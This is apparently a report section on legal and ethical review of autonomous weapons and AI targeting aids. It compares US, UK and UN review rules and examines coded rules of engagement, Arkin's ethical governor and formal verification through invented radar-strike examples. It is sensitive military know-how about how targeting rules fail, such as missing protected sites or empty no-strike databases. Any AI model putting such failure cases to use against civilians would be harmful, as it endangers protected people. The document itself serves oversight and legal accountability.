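States seldom publish the results of weapons reviews, and Article 36 does not require them to. A useful review describes how well a weapon performs and where it fails, which could help an enemy, and it may contain a manufacturer's secrets. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether reviewers considered the confidence threshold or what value they assumed.

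The article also does not address changes to a weapon that a state already owns. The usual reading, which the ICRC adopted in its 2006 guide to these reviews, is that a modified weapon needs a new review if the modification alters its function. That clearly covers a new target profile that lets an anti-radar weapon attack lorries. It is less clear that it covers lowering a threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, since the weapon still does the same job but accepts less certain identifications. But if the lawyers approved the weapon because it rarely mistook civilian radars for military ones, the lower threshold removes the basis for their approval. It is sensible for reviewers to record the settings and error rates they relied on, so that later staff can see when a change takes the weapon outside them.

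It is less clear whether decision-support software requires legal review. Nobody conducts a legal review of binoculars, although soldiers use them to find targets, and a program that displays satellite pictures is not very different. A program that picks out hundreds of buildings a day and recommends striking them is more plausibly part of a "method of warfare", because it changes how the force decides what to attack. One possible test is whether staff repeat the software's work or rely on it. If nobody else identifies the target, the software performs a function that lawyers would certainly examine in a missile. The treaty does not settle the question, and a state can make a respectable argument for not reviewing such software.

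### Which American directive is in force?

The most detailed public policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version appears to be public, and the Pentagon's website still carries the 2023 text, so that is the version to use. The yearly review applies to the policy and does not require anyone to review each weapon again.

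People who know the directive disagree about how much the rewrite matters. Michael Horowitz, a former official who helped write the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change in the president's memorandum. Gallego (2026), a US senator, was more worried, and warned the defence secretary in a letter that a rushed update could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might deliberately provoke such an accident, because a host country that lost civilians to an American weapon might close its bases to American forces. Reviewers therefore have another reason to ask how an opponent could exploit a rule, as well as whether it works in normal conditions.

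### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

The directive's central standard is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgement at the planning stage, much as in the Dutch "wider loop". The directive also sets out a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input. As Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it does not require a human operator to be in the loop. Officials often misdescribe this standard. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

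Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

At the first review, reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon's logic for selecting targets accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also check that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. At the second, they need a completed legal review, evidence from realistic tests, and a monitoring regime to catch later changes in the environment, the data inputs or how forces use the weapon. They also need proof that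 engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct faults found in operations.

That is quite close to rule-level review, at least on paper, but the exemptions are wide. The senior review is not required for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects, or for weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. All of these still need testing and a legal review.

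The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause covers the senior review and its checklist but does not mention the testing rules or the separate duty to conduct legal reviews, which suggests that both still apply after a waiver. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. An earlier act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive.

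Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. It also noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively. Notices to Congress partly address the concern about waivers, but they do not let anyone outside government read a review.

### What happens after the weapon changes

The directive has three separate provisions for changes to a weapon, and a given change may trigger one without the others.

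A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version, so that it falls outside the original approval. The policy does not define "substantially". A working group of officials will advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only if the service that owns it asks. The service has an interest in finding that the differences are not substantial, because otherwise the weapon must go through two more rounds of approval by busy senior Pentagon officials.

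The testing provision is broader and covers any change made after a weapon's first operational tests. Each change must go through appropriate testing to make sure that it has not degraded critical safety features. A retrained classifier therefore needs new tests even if nobody considers it substantially different. The Pentagon's chief of operational testing directs this work and can order a complete retest. It is less clear whether adjusting a threshold that the operator controls counts as a change to the system. There may be nothing new to test if the original tests covered every setting, but if they covered only 0.9, a unit that selects 0.8 is using the weapon at an untested setting. The directive tells commanders to use weapons in a manner consistent with their testing, which is probably the best argument against changing the threshold.

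The services must also conduct a legal review when they modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. This provision isn't limited to substantial modifications, so a strict reading could require a legal review of every software update. In practice, somebody presumably makes the important decision that most updates are too small to need one.

The directive sets no expiry date for an approval, so one could last thirty years if neither the weapon nor the conditions of war changed. Monitoring is supposed to detect such changes, but it competes with a force's other work, and the current pressure is to move quickly. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the defence secretary told officials in November to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". Components must still send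 completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel. But a reviewer who takes an extra month over a doubtful targeting rule may now appear in a report as the cause of a risk, which could push reviewers to approve doubtful rules.

### Software that only recommends

The directive applies only to weapon systems, so a headquarters program that recommends targets appears to fall outside it. Yet its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that find possible targets, point them out to operators and rank the ones selected. The same ranking software could therefore be covered if engineers built it into a launcher but not if they ran it on a server at headquarters, where it might affect far more strikes.

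Two proposals would move this boundary. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that assigns targets to drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon. Its definition covers any agent, whether or not it is part of a munition, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would include programs that may one day run whole fleets of drones, but not a program whose suggestions a person must approve, even if the person spends only twenty seconds on each.

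The House Armed Services Committee has gone further. Its version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The uses covered include target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another Washington research group, told the magazine that this would be a "big change", and that the Pentagon had used such software heavily to plan strikes in the war with Iran. Clark worries that nobody can readily reconstruct how the software reached its answer, whereas ordinary planning has built-in checks because many people with different expertise take part. Retired general Bill Bender supported oversight but feared that officials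 would be slow to loosen the controls as the software improved.

The bill's wording is better because a mistake in a rule spreads through recommendations as easily as through munitions, and the approving officer is a safeguard only to the extent that the officer checks those recommendations.

### The British approach

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout the armed forces and the ministry, from office tools to weapons, so it applies to software that recommends targets even without a special clause.

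The publication puts into practice five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for them. Teams assess the risks of a proposed use, riskier uses need more senior approval, and the work continues throughout the system's life. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Britain must also carry out separate Article 36 reviews.

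The British policy leaves fewer gaps than the American one, but a duty that lasts for the system's whole life gives less guidance on what to do after a particular change. A team that has just retrained a classifier needs to know whether to seek a new approval or only log the change. Under the American policy, the team must at least consider algorithms, missions, environments, targets and countermeasures. A policy that combined the British scope with the American list would be better than either.

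### The United Nations draft

The third text is an international document that is still in draft. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, set up a group of experts, the GGE on LAWS, to negotiate on autonomous weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, records the wording on which it had provisionally reached consensus.

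Under its fourth part, Box IV, states should conduct legal reviews when they study, develop, acquire or adopt such weapons, a list close to the wording of Article 36. They should also review any modification with "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Unlike the American test, this one focuses directly on the targeting functions, so a small change to the target profile might trigger a review even though a large change to the engine would not. Lowering the threshold for identifying targets would trigger one if the system then accepted enough additional targets.

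Measuring each modification by its own impact can miss a large cumulative change. If a developer retrains a model ten times, and each version makes 10 per cent more wrong matches than the one before, no single step looks alarming, but the final version makes about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰) times as many as the version the lawyers saw. The American directive handles this better because it compares the modified weapon with what senior officials originally approved. A state could read the UN draft in the same way, but the wording does not require this.

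Under the draft, states should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. The American directive treats this only as a matter for testing. If a weapon could lower its own threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 in flight, reviewers would have no chance to object to the change.

Most of these provisions use "should", but states "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of the law of war. A state could still discipline an operator, close the matter and leave the faulty rule in service. A bad rule could also produce a series of lawful but regrettable strikes, which would not trigger this duty.

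The group revised the text in 2026, and a draft report followed in July. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the changes. The July draft requires weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, words that do not appear in the December text. Traceability and explainability would help a lot in finding out why a classifier gave a weather radar a score of 0.93. The draft also calls for tests in realistic and variable environments, whereas the December text asked for realistic simulations.

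The December draft would have had states restrict these weapons to "military objects", but the July version dropped the restriction. In August the ICRC proposed restoring it, reworded as "military objectives by nature", and adding a ban on weapons that target people. These proposals would leave fewer rules to review by removing whole categories of target profile, but they would not change when a state must repeat a review.

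The group held its final session from 31 August to 4 September, and the ICRC (2026) urged states to use the draft as the basis for negotiating a binding treaty in 2027. The convention's review conference in November was to decide whether to open those negotiations. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty.

The provision on modifications would bind a state only if it became part of a treaty and that state consented to it, which may never happen. It is still evidence of what states with very different interests could accept, and it is modest enough that a military could adopt it now, without waiting for the talks in Geneva to produce a treaty.

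### Does the duty to verify a target include checking the tool?

All these texts leave gaps, particularly for decision-support software. Arguably, the law of war already fills many of them by requiring forces to do everything feasible to verify a target before attacking it.

Verifying a target includes judging how reliable the information about it is, which is one of the four tasks Sari identifies. Intelligence officers routinely do this with human informants, and would not pass on a tip without some idea of how often the informant had been right. If the information comes from a classifier, judging its reliability means knowing how often the classifier is wrong. A commander who has no idea how often it is wrong cannot judge how far to rely on a match, and so has not done everything feasible to verify the target.

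It follows that the check has to be recent and local, for a reason that some invented figures make clear. Suppose that a classifier set at 0.9 detects 95 per cent of military radars and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. Let *m* be the share of radars in the area that are military. The chance that a flagged radar really is military is then

0.95*m* ÷ (0.95*m* + 0.02(1 − *m*)).

On a front line where half of the radars are military, the weapon is right about 98 per cent of the time when it classifies a radar as military. On a coast with busy ports and airports, where one radar in fifty is military, that figure falls to 49 per cent, even though the software, threshold and test certificate are unchanged. A commander who relied on the front-line figure at the coast would have done very little to verify that a target was military.

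Soldiers who rely on an AI targeting system to decide whom to shoot have good reason to ask about its record. One objection is that soldiers trust other people to test their rifles, and the law has never expected them to repeat those tests before each battle. But a rifle, unlike a targeting system, provides no information about whom to shoot.

A better objection is that Article 57 addresses those who plan or decide on an attack, and a brigade commander cannot retest a neural network at short notice. "Feasible" has to allow for this. But the commander can ask for the latest error rates for this version of the software, and ask whether the test conditions resembled those where the force is now fighting. The institution above the commander has to have the answers ready. If it does not, the commander can still have staff check more targets individually or stop using the tool, so it seems hard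 to argue that carrying on as before is the only feasible option.

This duty is broader than any of the policies. It applies to recommendations as well as weapons, because it governs the attack rather than the equipment. The duty to take feasible precautions is also widely accepted as customary law, which binds states that never joined the Protocol. It arises again with every attack, so an old approval cannot satisfy it indefinitely. Its major drawback is weak enforcement, since no official has to sign anything and a court would probably consider the matter only years later, if at all.

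### Events that should reopen a review

The table compares the American directive with the December 2025 UN draft. Both cover only weapons, and the directive's senior review does not apply to the exempt categories. The table omits JSP 936 because its duty to manage risk throughout a system's life is general enough to cover every row. The duty to verify is equally general.

| Event | Department of Defense directive | GGE on LAWS draft |
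|---|---|---|
| New source of data | Monitoring must identify it; more testing if needed | Review if it is a modification with a significant impact on targeting or effects |
| Retraining | Testing and legal review; senior review if the algorithms differ substantially and exceed the approval | Review if the impact is significant |
| Changed threshold | Not named; testing if it counts as a change to the system | Not named; review if the impact is significant |
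| New theatre | Monitoring, and more testing if needed; senior review if the intended environment differs substantially and exceeds the approval | No review unless someone also modifies the weapon |
| New type of target | Senior review if the target set differs substantially and exceeds the approval | Review if a modification significantly affects targeting |
| New enemy countermeasure | Senior review of a modified weapon if the expected countermeasures differ substantially and exceed the approval | Not named |
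| Incident | No automatic senior review; engineers must be able to correct faults quickly | Investigation, reporting and action if it may have broken the law of war |
| Records growing old | No fixed interval | No fixed interval |

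## How can rules written by people be checked against law and ethics?

When a retrained classifier or a move to a new theatre reopens a review, somebody has to compare the targeting rule with the law. This is much easier if both a lawyer and a computer can use the rule as written. Engineers have been trying to write such rules for nearly twenty years, and their designs show which parts of the law fit into code and which parts they had to replace with something simpler.

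### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an early system of this kind in the late 2000s with US Army funding. He called it the "ethical governor," after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin's system sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and blocks any attack that fails its tests.

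The governor applies two kinds of written rule. Prohibitions come mostly from the law of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and stay in force from one mission to the next. Obligations come from the rules of engagement for a particular mission, such as an order to attack enemy convoys in a certain area. Each rule has a logical form for the computer, a description in plain English, and a note of where it came from. The governor lets an attack go ahead if it passes five checks:

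1. A person has authorised the mission and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need for force.
2. The system is certain enough of what the target is. Staff set this threshold before the mission.
3. No active prohibition applies.
4. At least one obligation applies.
5. Some combination of weapon and firing position would disable the target without too much harm to civilians. The governor searches for the least harmful one.

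If *c* is the system's certainty, *τ* the threshold, and *F* and *O* the prohibitions and obligations, then checks 2 to 4 amount to

*c* ≥ *τ* and not (*F*₁ or *F*₂ or …) and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or …).

Adding a prohibition to this formula can only reduce the set of attacks it permits, while adding an obligation can only expand it, so a reviewer with limited time should probably focus on the obligations.

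The law of war never obliges anyone to attack, so any obligation to do so comes only from the commander. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that permission alone is too weak a basis for lethal force. Requiring a specific order before the machine can fire also makes it easier to establish who is responsible.

A second program, the "responsibility advisor", records who takes responsibility for a mission. The operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and picks a mission that a commander has already approved. The program then displays and explains the mission's obligations one at a time, and the operator has to accept each of them. It displays a prohibition only if somebody has added or changed it since the operator's latest training. Finally, the operator types their name to take responsibility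 for the mission.

One operator can stop an attack immediately, but two people must enter separate codes to permit an attack that the governor has blocked. Before they do, the program lists every prohibition they would be violating. It then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it might be wiser to leave out this override. They also hold responsible the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate those rules into code.

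All this is rule-level review, at least in outline, but it was tested only lightly. An experimenter posing as a new user checked that the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions in two scenarios. One recreated a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The advisor correctly showed that the mission required attacks on such fighters but that the law forbade them near cultural property. Nobody had yet measured whether these messages improved operators' behavior, and the team described the work as a proof of concept.

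In a simulation of the same incident, the governor blocked the attack because somebody had labelled the cemetery a cultural landmark. Whoever applied that label had already settled whether an ordinary cemetery counts as one and what follows if fighters are using it, which a lawyer might want to discuss.

The Pentagon did not visibly adopt the idea. Arkin told Hyman, a science writer for Communications of the ACM, that you hand in such a project and "get little or no feedback". In an interview with Robohub, he described a version of the governor for health care. In December 2024, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, returned to the subject and announced seven contracts under a programme named ASIMOV (DARPA, 2024). The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it, which leaves open who writes the rules.

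### Legal tests on top of learned perception

Arkin's team kept opaque machine learning out of the ethical parts of their design. But a weapon that has to recognise vehicles in video will almost certainly use a learned rule to do it. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, propose a hybrid. Learned models perceive the situation and predict what each possible attack would do, and explicit code then applies the legal tests to those predictions. The system is hypothetical, and they make no claim that anyone could build all of it today. Its main variables are these:

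| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | The available decisions, each combining a target, a weapon and a method | Software, from intelligence about the situation |
| *R* | The possible results of each decision, with their probabilities | A prediction model |
| *MA* | The military advantage expected from a decision | A model trained on results that people have scored |
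| *IH* | The incidental harm to civilians expected from it | The same kind of model |
| *G* | The least that the commander wants to achieve | The commander |
| *p* | The highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage | Nobody yet |

Three of the tests are formulas based on Article 57. An attack is proportionate if *IH* ÷ *MA* ≤ *p*. To minimise harm, the system picks the decision with the lowest *IH* ÷ *MA*. If two targets offer a similar advantage, it picks the one that would harm civilians less. Other filters remove decisions that would break a weapons treaty or miss the commander's goals. The system ranks the remaining decisions by military advantage.

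Anyone can check formulas like these, and the published rule on similar targets contains a small error that would matter a great deal in a working weapon. Under that rule, the system selects *x* if *x* and *y* offer about the same advantage and *x* does less harm; otherwise it selects *y*. If *x* is a headquarters with an advantage of 8 and a harm of 1, and *y* is a lorry park with an advantage of 2 and a harm of 5, the advantages are not similar, so the system selects the lorry park, which offers less advantage and does more harm. If the labels are swapped, it selects the headquarters. The treaty provision does not apply to this pair, so the formula should not choose between them.

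A subtler problem is that the formula for minimising harm can select the more harmful weapon. Suppose a large bomb offers an advantage of 10 for a harm of 4, and a small one offers 7 for a harm of 3. The ratios of harm to advantage are 0.40 and 0.43, so the system uses the large bomb, which has the lower ratio. Article 57 requires attackers to minimise civilian harm, which is different from minimising harm per unit of advantage. Kwik and colleagues have a reason for using the ratio, since the law does not require commanders to take precautions that sacrifice too much of the advantage. But if the small bomb would achieve the aim of the attack, most lawyers would want to know why the system chose the large one.

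### Why proportionality resists coding

The value of *p* is missing because the law sets no figure for "excessive" harm, and there is no common unit for measuring a destroyed radar and a dead family. Commanders manage without one because, unlike software, they never have to express the comparison as a number.

Kwik and colleagues would have annotators score possible results of attacks for values such as military advantage and civilian life, then train a model to predict those scores. Small differences between annotators could then determine whether a strike counts as lawful. Suppose that *p*, the highest lawful ratio of harm to advantage, is 0.6 and a strike has an advantage of 6. A harm score of 3 gives a ratio of 0.5, which makes the strike lawful, but a score of 4 gives 0.67, which makes it unlawful.

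The military advantage of a strike also changes with the plan. Destroying a radar may be very valuable before an air raid but have little value afterward. The hybrid design includes the commander's goals in the evaluation, which should help, but people still have to teach the model how many civilian deaths those goals would justify.

A deeper problem is that the design gives the hard part of the legal judgement, weighing advantage and harm, to learned models whose reasoning nobody can read. The transparent part only performs a division and a comparison. Kwik and colleagues defend this by arguing that the law treats assessments of advantage and harm as subjective and sets no rigid standard for them. But one could equally conclude that somebody should have to give reasons for a judgement about killing people precisely because it is subjective.

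Arkin's governor used a simpler substitute, a grid with five levels of military necessity and four levels of expected civilian damage. It allowed no damage at necessity level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. The values were invented for the demonstration. In one simulation, an aircraft found an enemy convoy with a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi nearby. The governor found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack, applying limits that people had set before anyone knew there would be a taxi.

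Still, a reviewer can point to the cell in the grid and argue that it should be marked "forbidden". A trained model's scores have no such cell to dispute. A grid also applies the same standard on the fortieth day of a war as on the first, which tired officers may not.

Exclusion distances, like the 200 metres in the radar rule, are even cruder. Designers can also leave the judgement to a person and build software that supplies the relevant facts.

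### Athena AI

Athena AI, a decision-support system made by a small Australian company of the same name, takes this approach. Its classifier looks for people and objects that forces are not allowed to attack. It searches for non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of surrender or injury, and warns the operator if it finds any. The system also displays information such as the probability of blast damage and the classifier's confidence. The operator still decides whether an attack would be lawful.

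*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how lawyers and ethicists took part in the design. A former legal officer of the Australian Defence Force wrote scenarios that involved hard decisions based on limited intelligence. Academic researchers, defence scientists and industry reviewed the scenarios, and the team used them to work out the interface and the rules behind it. Philosophers, ethicists, lawyers and specialists in how people use machines then held a series of workshops to discuss what the law of war and the rules of engagement might look like as code.

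The result was a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews it every six months, based on the classifier's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons-review experts. Neither the American directive nor the UN draft contains a fixed review interval. The team also keeps a table of ethical risks that records what to do about each one, who must do it and by when. It can look up the training data, settings and test results for every neural network.

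The timing of legal review may matter as much as the documents. According to Roberson and colleagues, states usually carry out Article 36 reviews late in the process of buying a weapon, when there is little room to redesign it. Lawyers who are involved from the start can object to a rule while it is still easy to change.

The account comes from people involved in the project, including one from the company, and gives no error rates, so it is hard to know how much safer the tool makes anyone. Athena AI is meant to flag what should not be attacked, but an operator who has watched it flag a dozen ambulances may start to treat an unflagged vehicle as cleared for attack, when the classifier may have missed a red cross covered in mud.

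### Tracing and inspecting a rule

Good people in the workshop do not guarantee a good rule, so reviewers need ways to check the text they produce. The obvious place to start is to trace each clause to a legal or military source. Arkin's rules carried a note of their origin for this purpose. For the invented radar rule, the result might look like this:

| Clause | Source | What the reviewer should notice |
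|---|---|---|
| Classified as a military radar | The definition of a military objective | It does not cover a radar whose crew has surrendered |
| Confidence of at least 0.9 | The duty to verify, and the presumption of civilian status in case of doubt | The law contains no such number, so somebody has to justify it with test results |
| Set area and period | The commander's orders | The clause should expire with the orders |
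| No protected site recorded within 200 metres | Protection of hospitals and similar sites; precautions; proportionality | One distance is standing in for several different duties |

The reviewer should then work from the law back to the rule, looking for a clause that carries out each legal duty. Attackers must call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian, but the rule has no clause for this. It also has no clause protecting the people in an ordinary apartment block. Someone else may be responsible for those duties, but the reviewer needs that person's name.

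The next step, reading the code line by line, is tedious but necessary. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, translate four legal statements into executable rules. Three of the translations ran and looked right but contained the wrong rule. Two imposed a duty on the wrong people, and the third measured a distance with the wrong geometry. In one of the two duty errors, the comment beside the code described the correct result. Newer models would probably do better, but people make the same mistakes, and a lawyer who reads only the comments will miss them.

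The radar rule also depends on where the 200 metres are measured from. If the no-strike list stores a hospital as a single point in the middle of a building 150 metres long, a radar 220 metres from that point may be only 145 metres from the nearest ward.

Ordinary words such as "unless" can also make a rule ambiguous. An order to "hold fire unless the radar is transmitting, unless an officer has identified it" could mean that either fact is enough to allow an attack, that both are necessary, or that the officer's identification cancels the permission to fire. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) illustrates this problem with a care robot that must open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. Earlier researchers had treated "unless" as a kind of "or", which produces inconsistent rules when several exceptions follow each other. The remedy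 is to spell out what the machine does in each case, and drafters of rules for weapons might reasonably avoid "unless" altogether.

### Searching for conflicts and gaps

Rules that look fine individually can still clash. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes software that translates written rules into logic and searches for situations in which they go wrong. It looks for rules that nobody can ever follow without breaking another, rules that clash only in certain situations, redundant rules, rules that forbid something desirable, and sets of rules that fail to prevent something undesirable. In one of the paper's examples, a smoke alarm is going off and a person is lying on the floor but has not agreed to a call to the emergency services.

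Researchers have developed these methods mostly for robots in care and health settings. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) includes a system that monitors a patient's vital signs outdoors. If the patient withdraws part of their consent during a walk, one rule requires the monitoring to stop and another requires it to continue. The software identifies both rules, and the designers can trace the conflict back to the values behind them. A targeting staff could use the same kind of report, because a commander should choose between two conflicting military orders, and the choice should not depend on which one a programmer loaded last.

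Suppose the force adds a second rule to its radar weapon: *engage any radar that is tracking friendly aircraft*. A radar 150 metres from a listed hospital starts tracking an aircraft. The original rule doesn't permit an attack, but it doesn't prohibit one either, because its 200-metre limit applies only to the permission in that rule. The new rule has no such limit, so the weapon may fire. A reviewer who approved the new rule by itself might well assume that the limit still protected the hospital. The force can fix this by making the limit a separate prohibition that overrides every permission, as Arkin's governor does.

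Software can run this search much faster and far more thoroughly than a person, but it can only find a failure to prevent something if somebody has specified what to prevent. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) calls this fault insufficiency and defines it as a failure to prevent "normatively undesirable behaviours". People have to list those behaviours, so the search will miss weather radars if nobody has thought of them.

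Boundary cases help with some of the remaining problems because they make reviewers work out how the rule applies at its limits. Does a score of 0.8996 count as 0.90 if the screen displays it that way? Does the rule allow a strike if the weapon launches a minute before the period ends but arrives four minutes after? Does only the radar have to be inside the area, or the whole blast?

The worst case may be an empty database. If the no-strike list fails to load, the software finds no recorded sites, so the statement "no protected site is recorded within 200 metres" is true everywhere. The rule then permits attacks beside hospitals that are on the list.

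### What a mathematical proof can establish

Reviewers can test only a limited number of cases by hand. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program satisfies a stated property in every case. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, use a method called model checking. They build a precise model of the program, and software searches every course of action open to the model for one that breaks the property.

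Researchers have used model checking to verify machines that make ethical choices. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) verified a governor that predicts the consequences of a robot's options and removes the less ethical ones. In another project, an uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its ethical policy ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The possible landing sites are an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The model checker tried the different combinations of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would use the road only if no empty field was available.

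*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proves only that the machine chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the machine believes that a field is empty, it will land there, and even if the field is full of children, the proof is still valid.

Dennis and Fisher distinguish between proving that a program follows its rules and showing that the rules are right. They learned the difference from a smart home to which they had given a version of the principle of double effect, an old doctrine that also features in Arkin's work on civilian harm. The doctrine forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. Leaving the lights on counted as slightly bad (−1) because it uses electricity, while getting people to safety scored +10. When a fire broke out at night, people needed light to find their way out.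 The house did not start the evacuation because the lights were a bad means to a good end.

The code had no errors, and the rules looked sensible. Dennis and Fisher had missed the problem themselves, and they think many people would have approved the rules. Approval by a general or a panel of ethicists can therefore miss such problems too. Dennis and Fisher propose checking the rules against scenarios in which everyone agrees on the right result. For example, if there is a fire, the house must always try to evacuate. For the radar rule, a similar check might be that the weapon never attacks an airport's weather radar, whatever else is happening.

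More recent methods are broader. *Formal Raising* (2026) cites research by Ghosh and Smith that allows for changing circumstances and several machines acting at once, with an uncrewed aircraft as the example. But these methods still cannot check a whole weapon. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a full proof of a complex system as unrealistic, partly because some of the system's components are learned, but says formal methods could supply some of the evidence. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. In one of their cases, a robot arm for catching space debris, the requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation, but the physical hardware exposed gaps.

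### "No site recorded" and "no site present"

The radar rule is simple enough to verify in full. It permits an attack only if the target is more than 200 metres from the nearest protected site on record and the other three conditions hold.

A reviewer wants proof that the rule never permits an attack within 200 metres of a recorded site. The proof takes one line because *d*ᵣ > 200 is one of the conditions for *E*. Such a proof would be valuable in real software, which has thousands of lines of code between the database and the trigger.

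The distance that matters to civilians is *d*, the distance to the nearest protected site that is actually there. Suppose a clinic lost its building last week and moved into an empty school 60 metres from a military radar. The clinic sent its new coordinates to the attacking force, but nobody has added them to the record, where the nearest site is still 1,400 metres away. The classifier correctly gives the radar a score of 0.97, and all four conditions hold. The weapon fires, and the blast kills patients.

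The attack may well be unlawful, because the force could feasibly have read its own messages and learned about the clinic. The proof is still correct, because it was a proof about *d*ᵣ.

To get from one distance to the other, the reviewer has to assume that every protected site in the area is on the list, in the right place. Given that assumption, *E* guarantees that *d* > 200. A margin can allow for errors in position. If recorded positions can be wrong by up to 30 metres, the rule can require *d*ᵣ > 230. But no margin allows for a site missing from the list altogether, and no analysis of the program can show that the list is complete, so people have to go and check. The sites most likely to be missing are probably the ones that war creates, such as field clinics and shelters.

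A better rule would reverse the burden. At present the weapon may fire if nobody knows of a protected site nearby. It could instead require that somebody has looked, recently, and found none:

*Engage only if a named analyst has checked everything within 200 metres in the past six hours and found no protected site.*

Missing information, such as an empty database, now prevents an attack instead of permitting one. The analyst may still overlook a clinic in a basement, but at least a particular person will have checked at a particular time. This takes a lot of analysts' time, and some targets will be lost. For a weapon like the Harpy, the force would have to check the whole search area. Commanders will not like this, but it is roughly what the duty to take feasible precautions seems to require.

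Wiles finds the same boundary in tax software, the most successful example of law as code. The software does the arithmetic reliably, but people have to interpret which accounting categories fit the facts, and most cheating happens at that step.

Language models might help there, since they can read messages that nobody has entered into a database. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested a range of them on 136 military scenarios in March. The best scored 92.0 per cent for compliance with the law of war, and a small one scored 31.0 per cent. Most violations occurred because the model failed to notice a legal constraint in the situation. Stronger models have come out since, and one could usefully search the inbox for the clinic's message, as long as the other checks stay in place.

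The newest proposal for written rules, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), focuses mostly on records. It would pair paragraphs of a mission order with rules that a computer can apply, and have a legal officer review them. The system would refuse an action outside the rules or refer it to a commander, and would log who had approved what. The paper uses a fictional search-and-rescue drone as its worked example and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. The software would also reject targeting data if it could not verify where the data came from or whether someone had altered it. That check should stop an enemy from tampering with the no-strike list, but it would not have added the clinic to the list.

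## How can rules learned from data be audited?

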